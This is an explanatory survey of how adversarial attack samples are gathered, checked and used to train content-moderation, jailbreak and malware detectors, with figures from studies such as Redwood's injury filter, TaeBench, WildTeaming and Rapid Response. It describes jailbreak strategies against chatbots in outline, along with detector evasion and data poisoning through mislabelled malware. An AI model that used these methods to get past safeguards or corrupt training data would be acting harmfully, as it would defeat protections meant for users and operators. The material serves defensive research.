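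The detectors also improved on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test entries, from 60% accuracy to 95%. After the first round, in which 65% of the entries were hateful, the new detector's accuracy reached 91% on hateful text but fell to 67% on harmless text. The last detector reached 95% on hateful text and 93% on harmless text. The test isn't fully independent, because the annotators worked from a list of weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests.

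Harder samples were also harder to label. The agreement figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha fell as annotators took inspiration from real hate sites and wrote more implicit abuse. Experts reviewed several hundred disputed entries in every round.

When a small group of people writes the attack samples, a detector can learn the writers' individual habits. In the second round, some annotators reused one sentence many times and changed only the group it attacked, until Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates. The detector had partly learned the habits of individual writers, so it did well on test entries by annotators whose other entries were in the training data, but much worse on entries by annotators who had none there. Vidgen and colleagues therefore took about half of each test set from annotators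 who had contributed nothing to training.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a detector that would almost never fail. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the detector had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They chose injuries because ordinary people can recognise them and a fairly small model can learn the task.

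Ziegler and colleagues trained their first detector on 166,210 snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. They then attacked it in three ways. First, contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that displayed the detector's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the detector did not flag. Finally, contractors edited existing snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking a word brought up possible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

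| Source | Training samples | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Machine paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Edited with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The last column shows why the separate label check matters. Contractors were supposed to submit a handwritten snippet only if they thought it was injurious, but the labellers marked fewer than half of these snippets as injurious. The share was even lower among the paraphrases, perhaps because a paraphrase that leaves out the injury is more likely to get past the detector.

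Ziegler and colleagues trained one detector on ordinary snippets alone, then trained three more, adding another kind of attack sample each time. They removed an equal number of ordinary snippets at random, so all four detectors trained on 166,210 samples. Any difference between the detectors must therefore come from the content of the training data, not its size. Attack samples made up about 11% of the last detector's training data.

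The detectors used very low thresholds, around 0.002, and flagged about a quarter of harmless snippets. That false positive rate would be too high for a malware scanner, but a story generator can tolerate it because it can discard a flagged continuation and generate another. Human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

| Training data | Injuries missed in ordinary text | False positive rate |
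|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

Adversarial training had no visible effect on ordinary detection. With only two misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Finding those misses required labels for 100,033 snippets, so measuring a smaller difference this way would have required far more labeling.

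### Time to failure

Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long people needed to find a failure, dividing the total time spent attacking by the number of confirmed failures. If contractors work for 130 hours and find 300 failures, the time to failure is 26 minutes.

In the main experiment, each contractor attacked a randomly assigned detector each day without knowing which one it was. This spread the effort evenly and gave contractors time to learn a detector's weaknesses. Two other people confirmed each injury, and a third decided if they disagreed. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the editing tool. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

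| Attack method | Minutes per failure, original detector | Minutes per failure, final detector |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to write a successful attack by either method. The final detector also caught many of the tool-assisted attacks that had beaten earlier detectors. Attacks that beat the final detector usually worked on the earlier ones too, so most of its weaknesses were ones that training had failed to remove.

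Time to failure can distinguish detectors that make too few ordinary errors to compare, and measuring it gives attackers a chance to adapt. It also has a practical meaning, since an attacker with the tool who needs only one success against the final detector can expect to find it in under half an hour. But the result depends on the attackers, their tools and the definition of failure. The contractors saw a precise score after every edit, while a real attacker may learn only whether an input got through.

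Most of the failures the contractors found were borderline, with injuries that the text only implied. A researcher on the team, using the same tool but different tactics, took about an hour to find a continuation in which a character unambiguously dies. The average of 26 minutes therefore describes mostly mild failures, and there are too few serious ones to calculate a separate average.

Daniel Ziegler of the Redwood team, writing under the forum username dmz, later conceded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the tone of the team's original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled text or eliminated serious failures, and a colleague had since found another serious failure in about 40 minutes.

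The post also reports that the detector had barely learned the attack samples. At a threshold of 0.5, it let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted samples in the validation data, although most such samples were injurious. The gains measured at thresholds near 0.002 may therefore reflect small increases in very low scores. The post suggests that much of the improvement came from recognising signs of the attack method, such as odd wording from repeated substitutions. A detector that relies on such signs would be no better at catching an injury described in natural prose.

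According to dmz, the instructions partly caused the borderline samples. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so they wrote the faintest injuries that would count. Rewarding them for serious injuries might have produced more useful training data. The team had also updated the detector only once while collecting tool-assisted samples, which let contractors reuse simple tricks. dmz recommends many small batches with retraining after each, but presents this as informed speculation.

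### One round or twenty

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested frequent retraining directly, though on a different task, deciding whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Over 20 rounds, crowdworkers wrote statements about ten paragraphs under three conditions: with no model to fool, a fixed model, or a model retrained after every round. Each condition produced 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 to 7,700 passed a label check by at least three other workers.

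Experts wrote the test set of about 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model. Training on ordinary statements gave the best results after each of the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on statements from the retrained-model condition was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. People averaged 93.2%. Each attack statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still consider attack statements better value because the gains from ordinary data ended much sooner.

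Wallace and colleagues attribute the advantage to variety. Workers facing a retrained model wrote longer and more complex statements that resembled one another less. The labels were also harder to predict from the wording alone. A model given only the statement, without the paragraph, predicted the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary statements. When they trained a newer model on the same data, the ranking stayed the same but the gap narrowed, with accuracies of 85.8% and 83.1%.

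Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They ran a single round with fixed models and randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Workers received 75 cents for five questions about a short Wikipedia passage, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

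The table shows part of their results for BERT, a widely used language model. Each score is the share of questions where the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer. The first test uses questions that workers in an earlier project wrote to fool another model, RoBERTa. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia articles.

| Training questions | Questions written to fool RoBERTa | BioASQ | SQuAD |
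|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 11.0% | 23.5% | 42.6% |
| Random sample of all attempts to fool BERT | 12.4% | 30.3% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary questions | 9.1% | 35.1% | 56.4% |
| Existing data plus those that fooled BERT | 15.2% | 31.7% | 47.6% |
| Existing data plus random sample of attempts | 16.9% | 34.9% | 53.4% |
| Existing data plus ordinary questions | 9.4% | 38.8% | 57.0% |

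Training on questions meant to fool BERT improved results on other adversarial questions but worsened them elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead. Training on only the successful attempts gave worse results than training on all of them, even on the adversarial test. Adding the existing data raised scores on all three tests and reduced the gap on BioASQ and SQuAD.

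The incentives skewed what people wrote. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so workers who wanted the bonus avoided them. The development set of ordinary questions contained 148 that began with "when", while the equivalent set of questions that fooled BERT contained 50. A detector could have the same problem if its new training data contained only subtle attacks and none of the crude insults that make up much of what it normally has to detect.

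The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wallace and colleagues' gains were on new statements about the same ten paragraphs used in training. On two outside test sets, their attack data gave no advantage over ordinary data but did no harm. Retraining after every round explains only part of the difference, because workers wrote better training data even with a model that was never retrained than with no model.

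The amount of data per passage may matter more. Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700 statements per paragraph, whereas the BERT training sets of Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage. Ordinary data also gave better results early in the longer study, when each paragraph had fewer than 200 checked statements. The single-round study may therefore have ended too early to find a benefit from attack data, but testing this would require many rounds on a large range of passages.

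Neither study involved a security detector, and nobody attacked the finished models. Question answering also has many possible answers, while a detector only has to separate two classes. The results are most relevant to how ordinary performance changes when attack samples dominate the training data. Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit existing questions instead of writing from scratch, which would stop them from avoiding whole topics. Ziegler and colleagues started from existing text in their tool-assisted attacks, but most of the resulting injuries were still borderline, so this approach doesn't remove the need to reward the right kind of failure.

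## Finding and checking attack samples with automated detection and manual review

Paid contributors can only guess what real attackers will try, but once a detector is in use, developers can collect real attacks from its traffic for training. The most useful attacks are the ones the detector passed as benign. These are also the hardest to find, because the detector gave them the same label as the benign messages around them.

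### The attacks that nobody flagged

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. The detector flags 60 of the attacks and about 1,000 benign messages. The other 40 attacks are somewhere among the roughly 999,000 messages it passed. The developers can't read all of these, so they have to choose:

| Messages reviewed | Number of reviews | Missed attacks found | Reviews per missed attack |
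|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the detector flagged | 1,060 | 0 | – |
| Random unflagged messages | 10,000 | 0.4 on average | 25,000 |
| The 5,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores | 5,000 | 30 | 167 |

Reviewing the flagged messages confirms 60 attacks and exposes 1,000 false alarms, but it can't find the 40 attacks that the detector didn't flag.

The last row assumes that 30 of the missed attacks scored just below the threshold. This is plausible for attacks that differ only slightly from those the detector was trained on. An unfamiliar kind of attack may score as low as a friendly greeting, and the 10 attacks that nobody finds could all be of that kind. The procedure therefore introduces selection bias, because the detector's own scores determine which attacks are added to its training set. If the developers repeat it every month, they will keep adding near misses and never add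 the attacks that the detector handles worst.

Random review avoids the bias but is very inefficient. A sample of 10,000 unflagged messages has only about a one in three chance of containing any of the 40 missed attacks. If it contains none, the standard 95% upper limit is 3 attacks per 10,000 messages, or about 300 in total, so the developers couldn't tell whether the detector had missed 40 attacks or 300.

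### Combining several ways of selecting

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected training data for a detector of sexual, hateful, violent and similar text. OpenAI drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest version of the detector. To get texts for labelling, it chose some at random, some from those with high scores, and some from those with scores closest to 0.5, where the detector was least certain.

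They also weighted each group of texts in the selection by the square root of its size, so that common kinds of text did not crowd out rare ones. A group of 10,000 texts then gets 10 times the weight of a group of 100, instead of 100 times.

The test of the method started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the method scored 500,000 texts and selected about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the selected texts were undesired, compared with 3.4% of texts picked at random. The difference matters most for rare categories. Hateful threats of violence made up 0.03% of the random texts and 0.67% of the selected ones, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 13 of them instead of fewer than one. The resulting detector improved more in every category than one trained on random selections.

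The 40% figure is weak evidence about missed attacks, though, because it combines all three selection methods. A developer can get a high share of undesired texts simply by choosing high-scoring ones, which the detector already catches. Where to look for near misses also depends on the detector's threshold, which isn't always 0.5. The injury filter built by Ziegler and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.002, so a text scoring 0.5 was far above it.

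Some sources of samples don't depend on the detector's scores. In *How Roblox Uses AI to Moderate Content on a Massive Scale*, Roblox (2025) describes how it collects training examples for moderating its gaming platform, where users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. Like OpenAI, it selects cases that previously confused its models, but it also takes examples from user reports, simulated attacks and appeals. If a reviewer overturns a decision after an appeal, Roblox adds the message to its training data.

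User reports can identify abusive messages that the detector missed, while appeals usually concern messages that it wrongly removed. Reports are biased toward harm that people notice. The target of an insult will usually notice it, but the owner of an infected computer may not notice the infection.

Developers can also find attacks by looking for their effects. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gathered jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules) from two public collections of chatbot conversations. It started with the single-exchange conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the user's prompt or the chatbot's reply. Including flagged replies helps because the tool sometimes misses subtle prompts, and a harmful reply can reveal a prompt that looked innocent.

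A chatbot with light safety training then answered each prompt, and the researchers kept only the prompts whose answers a second detector, Llama Guard, classified as harmful, leaving about 16,850. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 label the rest and propose new tactics. This produced 105,438 labels, which the researchers clustered by meaning into 5,688 groups.

This is an efficient way to organise a large log, but the prompts had all passed three automated tests before a person read any of them. If the moderation tool missed both the prompt and the reply, the attack never entered the collection. A prompt that worked only on a stronger chatbot could also drop out at the second step. The 5,688 groups therefore show that the detected jailbreaks varied widely, but not how many kinds went undetected.

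### Searching for similar cases

Once reviewers have confirmed an attack, developers can search for others like it. Sentinel, which Roblox (2025) released as open-source software, looks for signs of child grooming. It converts each message into an embedding and compares it with two collections, one of ordinary chat from users with clean records and one of about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators had found clear violations. Messages closer to the second collection get higher risk scores.

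A single message is rarely conclusive, so Sentinel examines each user's scores over time. Averaging them would hide a few worrying messages among many harmless ones. Suppose one user's 100 messages all score close to 0.10, while another user has 95 messages at 0.08 and 5 at 0.48. Both average 0.10, but the second user's scores have a long upper tail. Sentinel measures this asymmetry, or skewness, and adjusts for the number of messages so that users don't appear riskier just because they send more.

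Trained analysts then review the flagged cases, and their decisions update the examples and training sets. According to Roblox, Sentinel accounted for 35% of the cases detected in the first half of 2025 and helped the company file about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation, often before any user complained. Roblox's figures don't include how many cases Sentinel missed or how many harmless users it flagged.

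Google uses a similar idea to find ads that are offensive for a particular search, such as a revealing dress shown to someone shopping for an eight-year-old. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, start with a small set of ads that people have labelled offensive. They link ads that have similar images or lead to similar web pages, then spread the "offensive" label along the links. They use the ads that receive a strong enough label to help find borderline cases for training. Because the links depend on images and web pages, an advertiser can't break them just by rewriting the ad's text.

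The samples come from both ads that users saw and ads that existing filters rejected. The ads that users saw include the attacks those filters missed. The rejected ads are needed too, because a new detector trained without them might let through ads that the filters already catch.

Google's live detector has to be small and fast because it processes about 100 billion pairs of searches and ads a day. A larger "teacher" model labels millions of borderline cases to train the small one, and later rescores samples of live traffic to check its performance. Messages that two models score very differently are also worth reviewing. A message that scores 0.1 on one detector and 0.9 on another may be an attack that only one of them detects, even though neither score is near 0.5. But the small detector learned from the teacher's labels, so the two will often make the same mistakes, which comparing their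 scores can't reveal.

In a live test, the new detector reduced the number of offensive ads shown by more than 80% at the same false positive rate. A third Google model judged the results. Kumar and colleagues gave this judge a different design from the teacher's to reduce shared blind spots, although both are Gemini models. The test compared the whole system with an older one, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from searching for similar ads.

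### Checking the labels

Reviewers still have to decide which of the candidates found by searching are attacks. Developers usually ask several people to label the same examples and measure how often they agree. Roblox requires at least 80% agreement on its evaluation data and treats lower agreement as a sign that its policy or moderator training may be confusing.

Plain agreement can be misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose two annotators each read the same 1,000 messages and flag 10, but choose entirely different ones. They agree on 980 messages, or 98%, without agreeing on a single attack. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, compares the observed agreement p₀ with the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

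$$\kappa = \frac{p_0 - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two annotators who each flag 1% of messages at random would agree 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02% of the time. Observed agreement of 98% at these rates gives a kappa of about −0.01, so the annotators agree no better than chance. If each annotator flagged half of the messages, chance agreement would be 50%, and 80% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. An 80% agreement standard is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common violations are in the data.

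Markov and colleagues found the same problem when they audited their annotators' work. On random samples, the annotators agreed closely with an expert auditor because nearly every text was harmless. So for each category, they instead audited 10 texts that annotators had labelled undesired and 10 to which the detector gave a probability above 50%. The auditor could then find harmless texts that annotators had wrongly flagged in the first group and undesired texts they had overlooked in the second. This works much better for rare categories, but it misses texts that fool both the annotator and the detector, which are the ones a developer most needs for adversarial training.

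Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a label is correct, because annotators can all miss the same coded insult. Companies therefore compare annotators' answers with a "golden set" of expert-labelled examples. Kumar and colleagues keep labels only from people who do well on such a set and combine conflicting labels by majority vote. But their golden set consists of clear cases, so a good score is weak evidence that someone can judge subtle ones. Experts also review likely mistakes, such as ads that a preliminary model confidently classified differently from the annotators.

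Label quality limited Google's earlier detector. Repeating the few offensive examples during training often amplified the mistakes in their labels, and larger models tended to become more confident in wrong answers. Offensive ads were rare, which made labeling mistakes more likely because annotators lose concentration when they read a long stream of harmless ads. A review queue with a higher proportion of attacks can therefore improve the labels as well as save time.

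Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used their detector to find mistakes in existing labels. They periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the half it wasn't trained on. They flagged every text whose label disagreed with the model's prediction and audited a random portion of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of the audited texts had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts.

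A detector can learn the wrong pattern from correctly labeled examples if they are unbalanced. In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants" were hateful, and OpenAI's model learned to flag the phrase by itself. To find such cases, the team kept deleting words from training texts as long as the model still gave them a high score. This shortened the texts from an average of 722 characters to 16. In about 97% of cases the remaining words were unsafe, and the team inspected the rest by hand. The same risk applies to attack samples. If every misspelled message in the training data is an insult, the detector may learn to flag misspelling.

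### Filtering a million altered comments

Automated attacks produce samples far faster than people can check them. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) tried to automate most of the checking. They ran 25 attacks, including DeepWordBug, PWWS, TextFooler and 20 variants of ToxicTrap, on toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and on offensive tweets. The attacks changed characters, words or both until one of three toxicity detectors classified the text as benign.

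Many of the attack samples were no longer toxic. One attack changed a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running a city into a remark about "capable geeks". The detector correctly passes this sentence, but the usual rule would add it to the training data with the toxic label of its seed.

Zhu and colleagues applied four filters in order. After each one, people judged a random sample of 200 of the remaining texts:

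| Filter | Samples left | Judged toxic | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 936,742 | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Grammar | 425,048 | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Naturalness | 401,782 | 87.97% | 85.25% |
| Toxicity label | 264,672 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

The duplicate filter removed exact copies, which made up nearly half of the texts. Several attacks can make the same change to the same seed, so the raw total greatly overstated the variety of the samples. A standard proofreading tool then removed texts with poor grammar, about 11% of the remainder.

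A classifier then assessed whether a person could plausibly have written the text. Internet slang was acceptable, but random-looking strings were not. Under the guidelines, annotators also had to consider whether the author seemed to have deliberately replaced characters to disguise the meaning. If annotators counted such replacements as unnatural, the filter could have removed some realistic attacks.

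The toxicity filter kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic. One was Mistral-7B, a general language model that was given five worked examples and was 76% accurate. The other, a specialised toxicity classifier called ToxiGen-RoBERTa, initially recognised only 56% of the toxic attack samples in a test set, so it often missed the same attacks that ordinary detectors missed. Further training on about 2,600 human-labelled samples raised its recognition rate to 93%.

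People therefore produced the training data for the filters and then checked the filters' output. Three annotators judged each text, and a fourth decided when the three weren't unanimous. The classifiers' test scores are probably somewhat too high, because Zhu and colleagues left out texts that annotators had marked "unsure". The models also used different definitions. Annotators had to mark any text that contained or requested material on a broad list of subjects, including sexual topics, while Mistral's task was to detect rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language.

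### What a check of 200 samples can show

For a share p measured on n random samples, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 samples, the initial toxicity rate of 88.53% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, and the final rate of 94.17% has one of about 3.2. The measured increase is 5.64 points, but the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 11 points. The 6.36-point increase in naturalness is less certain because its range includes zero. The changes after the first three filters are too small to show whether those filters affected toxicity. These ranges are approximate because the published percentages aren't multiples of 0.5%, so they can't be simple counts out of 200.

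If the estimates are right, the share of wrong labels fell from about 11.5% to 5.8%. That still leaves around 15,000 harmless texts labelled as toxic in the final set.

The table also suggests that the last filter discarded many good samples. Before this filter, about 88% of the 401,782 texts (roughly 353,000) were toxic. Afterwards, about 94% of the remaining 264,672 (roughly 249,000) were toxic. The filter therefore removed about 104,000 toxic texts to remove 33,000 harmless ones. These numbers are rough, but more than half of the discarded texts would still be toxic even at the unfavourable ends of both margins.

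Requiring two models to agree makes this kind of loss likely, because a mistake by either one removes the text. The lost samples may also be unusually valuable. An insult that fools both the original detector and a toxicity classifier used to check its label is a strong attack, but this filter would discard it. To keep such texts, developers could have human reviewers check the cases where the two models disagree.

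### The filtered set as a test

Zhu and colleagues used the filtered samples to test four existing detectors. They also ran the attacks in the opposite direction, changing harmless texts until a detector flagged them. The table shows the results for texts made from Wikipedia comments. The researchers did not publish a rate for NeMo Guardrails on the original comments.

| Detector | Original toxic comments missed | Altered toxic comments missed | Altered benign comments flagged |
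|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.14% | 36.20% | 81.27% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 24.10% | 21.68% | 33.40% |
| Llama Guard | 43.83% | 77.22% | 3.49% |
| NeMo Guardrails | – | 8.94% | 60.30% |

NeMo Guardrails looks the most robust if we count only missed attacks, but it also flagged most of the altered benign comments. Llama Guard missed more attacks but flagged fewer benign comments. OpenAI's tool missed slightly fewer altered comments than original ones, so its misses are not good evidence that the attacks worked. It may have applied a different definition of toxicity.

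### Does filtering improve training?

For the training experiment, Zhu and colleagues added attack samples to about 1.48 million ordinary Wikipedia comments and trained two detectors, one based on DistilBERT and one on Detoxify. They cut the unfiltered and filtered sets to the same size, and both contained only toxic attack samples. TaeBench+ is the filtered set plus altered benign texts, and the balanced version repeats those benign texts until they are as numerous as the toxic ones. F1 measures performance on ordinary comments.

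| Detector | Samples added | F1 | Attack success | Altered benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 81.38% | 74.99% | 56.38% |
| DistilBERT | Unfiltered | 79.24% | 16.55% | 76.31% |
| DistilBERT | Filtered | 80.41% | 14.58% | 75.05% |
| DistilBERT | TaeBench+ | 81.87% | 12.66% | 65.52% |
| DistilBERT | Balanced TaeBench+ | 82.04% | 16.29% | 53.02% |
| Detoxify | None | 84.04% | 54.28% | 1.59% |
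| Detoxify | Unfiltered | 82.61% | 22.92% | 23.81% |
| Detoxify | Filtered | 82.82% | 23.25% | 23.02% |
| Detoxify | TaeBench+ | 82.95% | 22.80% | 20.63% |
| Detoxify | Balanced TaeBench+ | 82.39% | 22.92% | 3.97% |

Adding attack samples, filtered or unfiltered, greatly reduced the attack success rate for both detectors. Filtering reduced it by a further 2 percentage points for DistilBERT, but unfiltered samples worked very slightly better for Detoxify. Each setting has only one result, so differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

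The test favours filtering because its samples had passed the same filters as the filtered training set. A detector trained on unfiltered data was partly trained on ungrammatical or unnatural texts, which the test excluded. The raw samples also contained many duplicates, so the unfiltered set probably had fewer distinct texts. Any small advantage that filtering gave DistilBERT might come from removing duplicates, which takes almost no effort, rather than from checking labels.

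Making the two sets equal in size isolates the effect of sample quality. Developers, however, would be choosing between all 530,000 raw samples made from the Wikipedia training comments and the 198,000 left after filtering, and the experiment doesn't show which would work better. It does show that a detector can learn a lot from attack samples even when roughly one label in nine is wrong.

The paper describes the gain as robustness against unseen attacks. The test samples were new, but they came from the same 25 attacks as the training samples. The results therefore don't show whether training or filtering helps against another attack family.

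### Benign texts with the same alterations

Detoxify's false alarm rate on altered benign texts rose from 1.59% to about 23%, with or without filtering. This increase was larger than any effect of filtering. When the training data contains no altered benign texts, a detector can reduce its training loss by treating signs of alteration as evidence of toxicity.

DistilBERT's balanced accuracy on altered texts, the average of the shares of toxic and benign texts it classified correctly, rose from 34% without attack samples to 55% with the filtered ones. Flagging every text would give 50%, so despite the large drop in attack success, the detector could barely separate altered toxic texts from altered benign ones. Balanced TaeBench+ raised the figure to 65%. For Detoxify, the corresponding increase was from 77% to 87%, and its false alarm rate fell to 3.97% while attack success stayed the same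 as with unfiltered samples.

Detoxify's false-alarm rates appear to come from only 126 texts, the altered benign tweets in the test set. The paper labels the results as coming from Wikipedia comments, but the rates match whole numbers out of 126 and not out of 1,575, the number of altered benign comments. If the rates do come from tweets, the balanced set reduced false alarms from 29 texts to 5, which is too large a change to be chance. But tweets were already easier for Detoxify, whose existing version had flagged 2.38% of the altered benign tweets and 81.27% of the altered benign comments. The balanced set may not come as close to eliminating false alarms on comments.

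Altered benign texts were also scarce, as only 4,193 of the 102,667 that the attacks produced passed filtering. The toxicity check alone removed about 90% of those that reached it. Some alterations may have made harmless texts toxic. But the attacks had also searched for changes that make a toxicity detector raise a false alarm, and the label checkers were toxicity detectors, so they may have rejected many texts that were still benign. About 1,500 of the texts that passed went into the Wikipedia training set, compared with 198,000 toxic samples, so balancing the two classes required around 130 copies of each benign text. Checking a few thousand rejected benign texts by hand might have added more variety than the extra copies did.

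### Poisoning through wrong labels

Wrong labels can also come from an attacker. Data poisoning means corrupting a detector's training data so that the trained detector fails in a way that suits the attacker. The attacker may not need access to the data, because many developers label new files with an existing detector. The attacker may only need to release altered malware that this detector classifies as benign.

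*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* simulates this process. Its five attack programs produced 44,347 altered files from malware with known family names and 33,596 from malware sorted by type, such as spyware. The simulation adds some of these files to a new detector's training data and labels a chosen share of them as benign, as if they had fooled the detector that supplied the labels. With a share of zero, this is ordinary adversarial training. The experiment trained 99 detectors for each dataset, one for each combination of 11 mislabeled shares and nine amounts of added files, which ranged from 0.1% to 20% of the training data.

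With no files added to the training data, 26.1% of the altered malware in the family dataset evaded the detector. When the added files made up 0.5% of the training data and all had the wrong label, 92.8% evaded it. The F1 score on unaltered files was 0.996 in both cases, so a developer who tested only on those files would miss the increase in evasion.

Random labelling mistakes are usually much less harmful than mistakes concentrated in one attack family, because correctly labelled examples of similar files outnumber them. Suppose a training set has 100,000 files, half of them malicious, and 500 of the malicious files are labelled benign, for an overall error rate of 0.5%. If the mistakes are spread evenly, about 1% of the labels in each group of similar malware are wrong, and the detector still learns to flag that group. If the 500 files are the only examples of one attack family, every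 label in that family is wrong, and the detector learns to treat the family's alterations as a sign of a benign file.

The intermediate results partly support this explanation. With 10% of the added files mislabelled, training still reduced evasion in nearly all cases. In the family dataset, evasion rose above its starting level once 20% were mislabelled, even though most of the added files had correct labels. In the type dataset, where 72.9% of altered files initially evaded the detector, training still reduced evasion at 20% and sometimes at 30%. There is therefore no fixed error rate below which mislabelled attack samples are safe.

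The results on the family dataset may exaggerate the effect for a typical detector. That dataset contained many similar files, and a detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type dataset, so it had learned a narrow set of patterns. The attack programs also sometimes returned the same file for different inputs or failed to change the input. The researchers discovered this only after the poisoning experiment, but it affected fewer than 1% of the family samples, too few to explain a rise of 67 points. They did not check whether the altered programs still worked, so some evasions may be invalid.

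The direction of the labelling error also matters. The mislabelled texts in TaeBench were harmless ones marked as toxic, which make a detector trained on them more likely to raise false alarms. In the malware simulation, real attacks had benign labels, which make a detector more likely to miss attacks.

The check that OpenAI used for accidental mistakes could easily miss this kind of poisoning. If the mislabelled files are spread across both halves of the training data, a model trained on either half learns to classify the attack family as benign. Its predictions then match the wrong labels in the other half, so the check flags nothing. Labels from a different source, such as people who run the program and observe what it does, don't have this weakness. Developers would also need to test the retrained detector on altered malware whose labels they had confirmed in this way.

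## Adding generated attacks to the training data

Developers often have only a handful of examples of a new attack, because people write attacks slowly and real ones are hard to find in a detector's traffic. A language model can turn that handful into thousands of training samples, or generate attacks that nobody has tried yet. There are three main methods:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where the label comes from | How it fails |
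|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying known attacks | A few observed attacks | Paraphrases, translations or versions with a different goal | The original attack | The copies all share one idea, or no longer work as attacks |
| Generating from written rules | A description of what is forbidden and what is allowed | Requests and answers of both kinds | The rule that the generator had to follow | The generator refuses or drifts off topic, or the developers overlook a kind of attack |
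| Alternating training | Ordinary labelled examples | Attacks aimed at the current detector | The seed, or a fixed label for everything the attacking model writes | The attacking model makes only one kind of change |

### Multiplying a few observed attacks

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues added machine paraphrases to their injury filter's training data as one of three kinds of attack sample. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well developers could block a new jailbreak after seeing it only once or a few times. Their whole defence relied on generating more attack samples from those few examples.

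Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak strategies, such as putting a request in code or working up to it over a long conversation. For each strategy, a language model generated 1,000 variants of the observed examples. It first summarised how an example worked, then wrote a similar attack with a different harmful goal. Six observed attacks, one per strategy, could become about 6,000 training samples. They used these samples and harmless prompts to fine-tune a version of Llama Guard that checks each prompt before a chatbot answers it.

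With one observed example per strategy, adding generated attacks to the training data reduced the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% on average. It reduced the success rate of unseen variants of the same strategies by 93.6%. These reductions are relative, so a 50% success rate would fall to 0.2% for new attacks and 3.2% for unseen variants.

The unseen variants were still close to the training attacks. For coded requests, the detector trained on two codes and the test used a third. Another variant was a longer version of the same kind of prompt. Every strategy in the test had at least one example in training, so the results show transfer within an attack family, not to a new one. Transfer also depended on the defence. Peng and colleagues had a language model write text-matching patterns from the same samples. These patterns worked well against familiar variants but lost much more of their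 effect against unseen ones than the detector did.

Adding copies cut the attack success rate across both kinds of test from 12% with no copies to about 1.3% with 1,000 copies per strategy. Peng and colleagues kept the training set the same size by repeating samples when they had fewer copies, so the improvement must come from differences among the copies and not from more training steps.

The choice of generator mattered less. Going from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) lowered attack success by about 40% in relative terms, but it did not fall steadily across the models in between. Peng and colleagues ranked the generators by their scores on a general knowledge test, and they suggest that other qualities may matter more, including how varied a model's copies are and how readily it complies with requests to write attacks.

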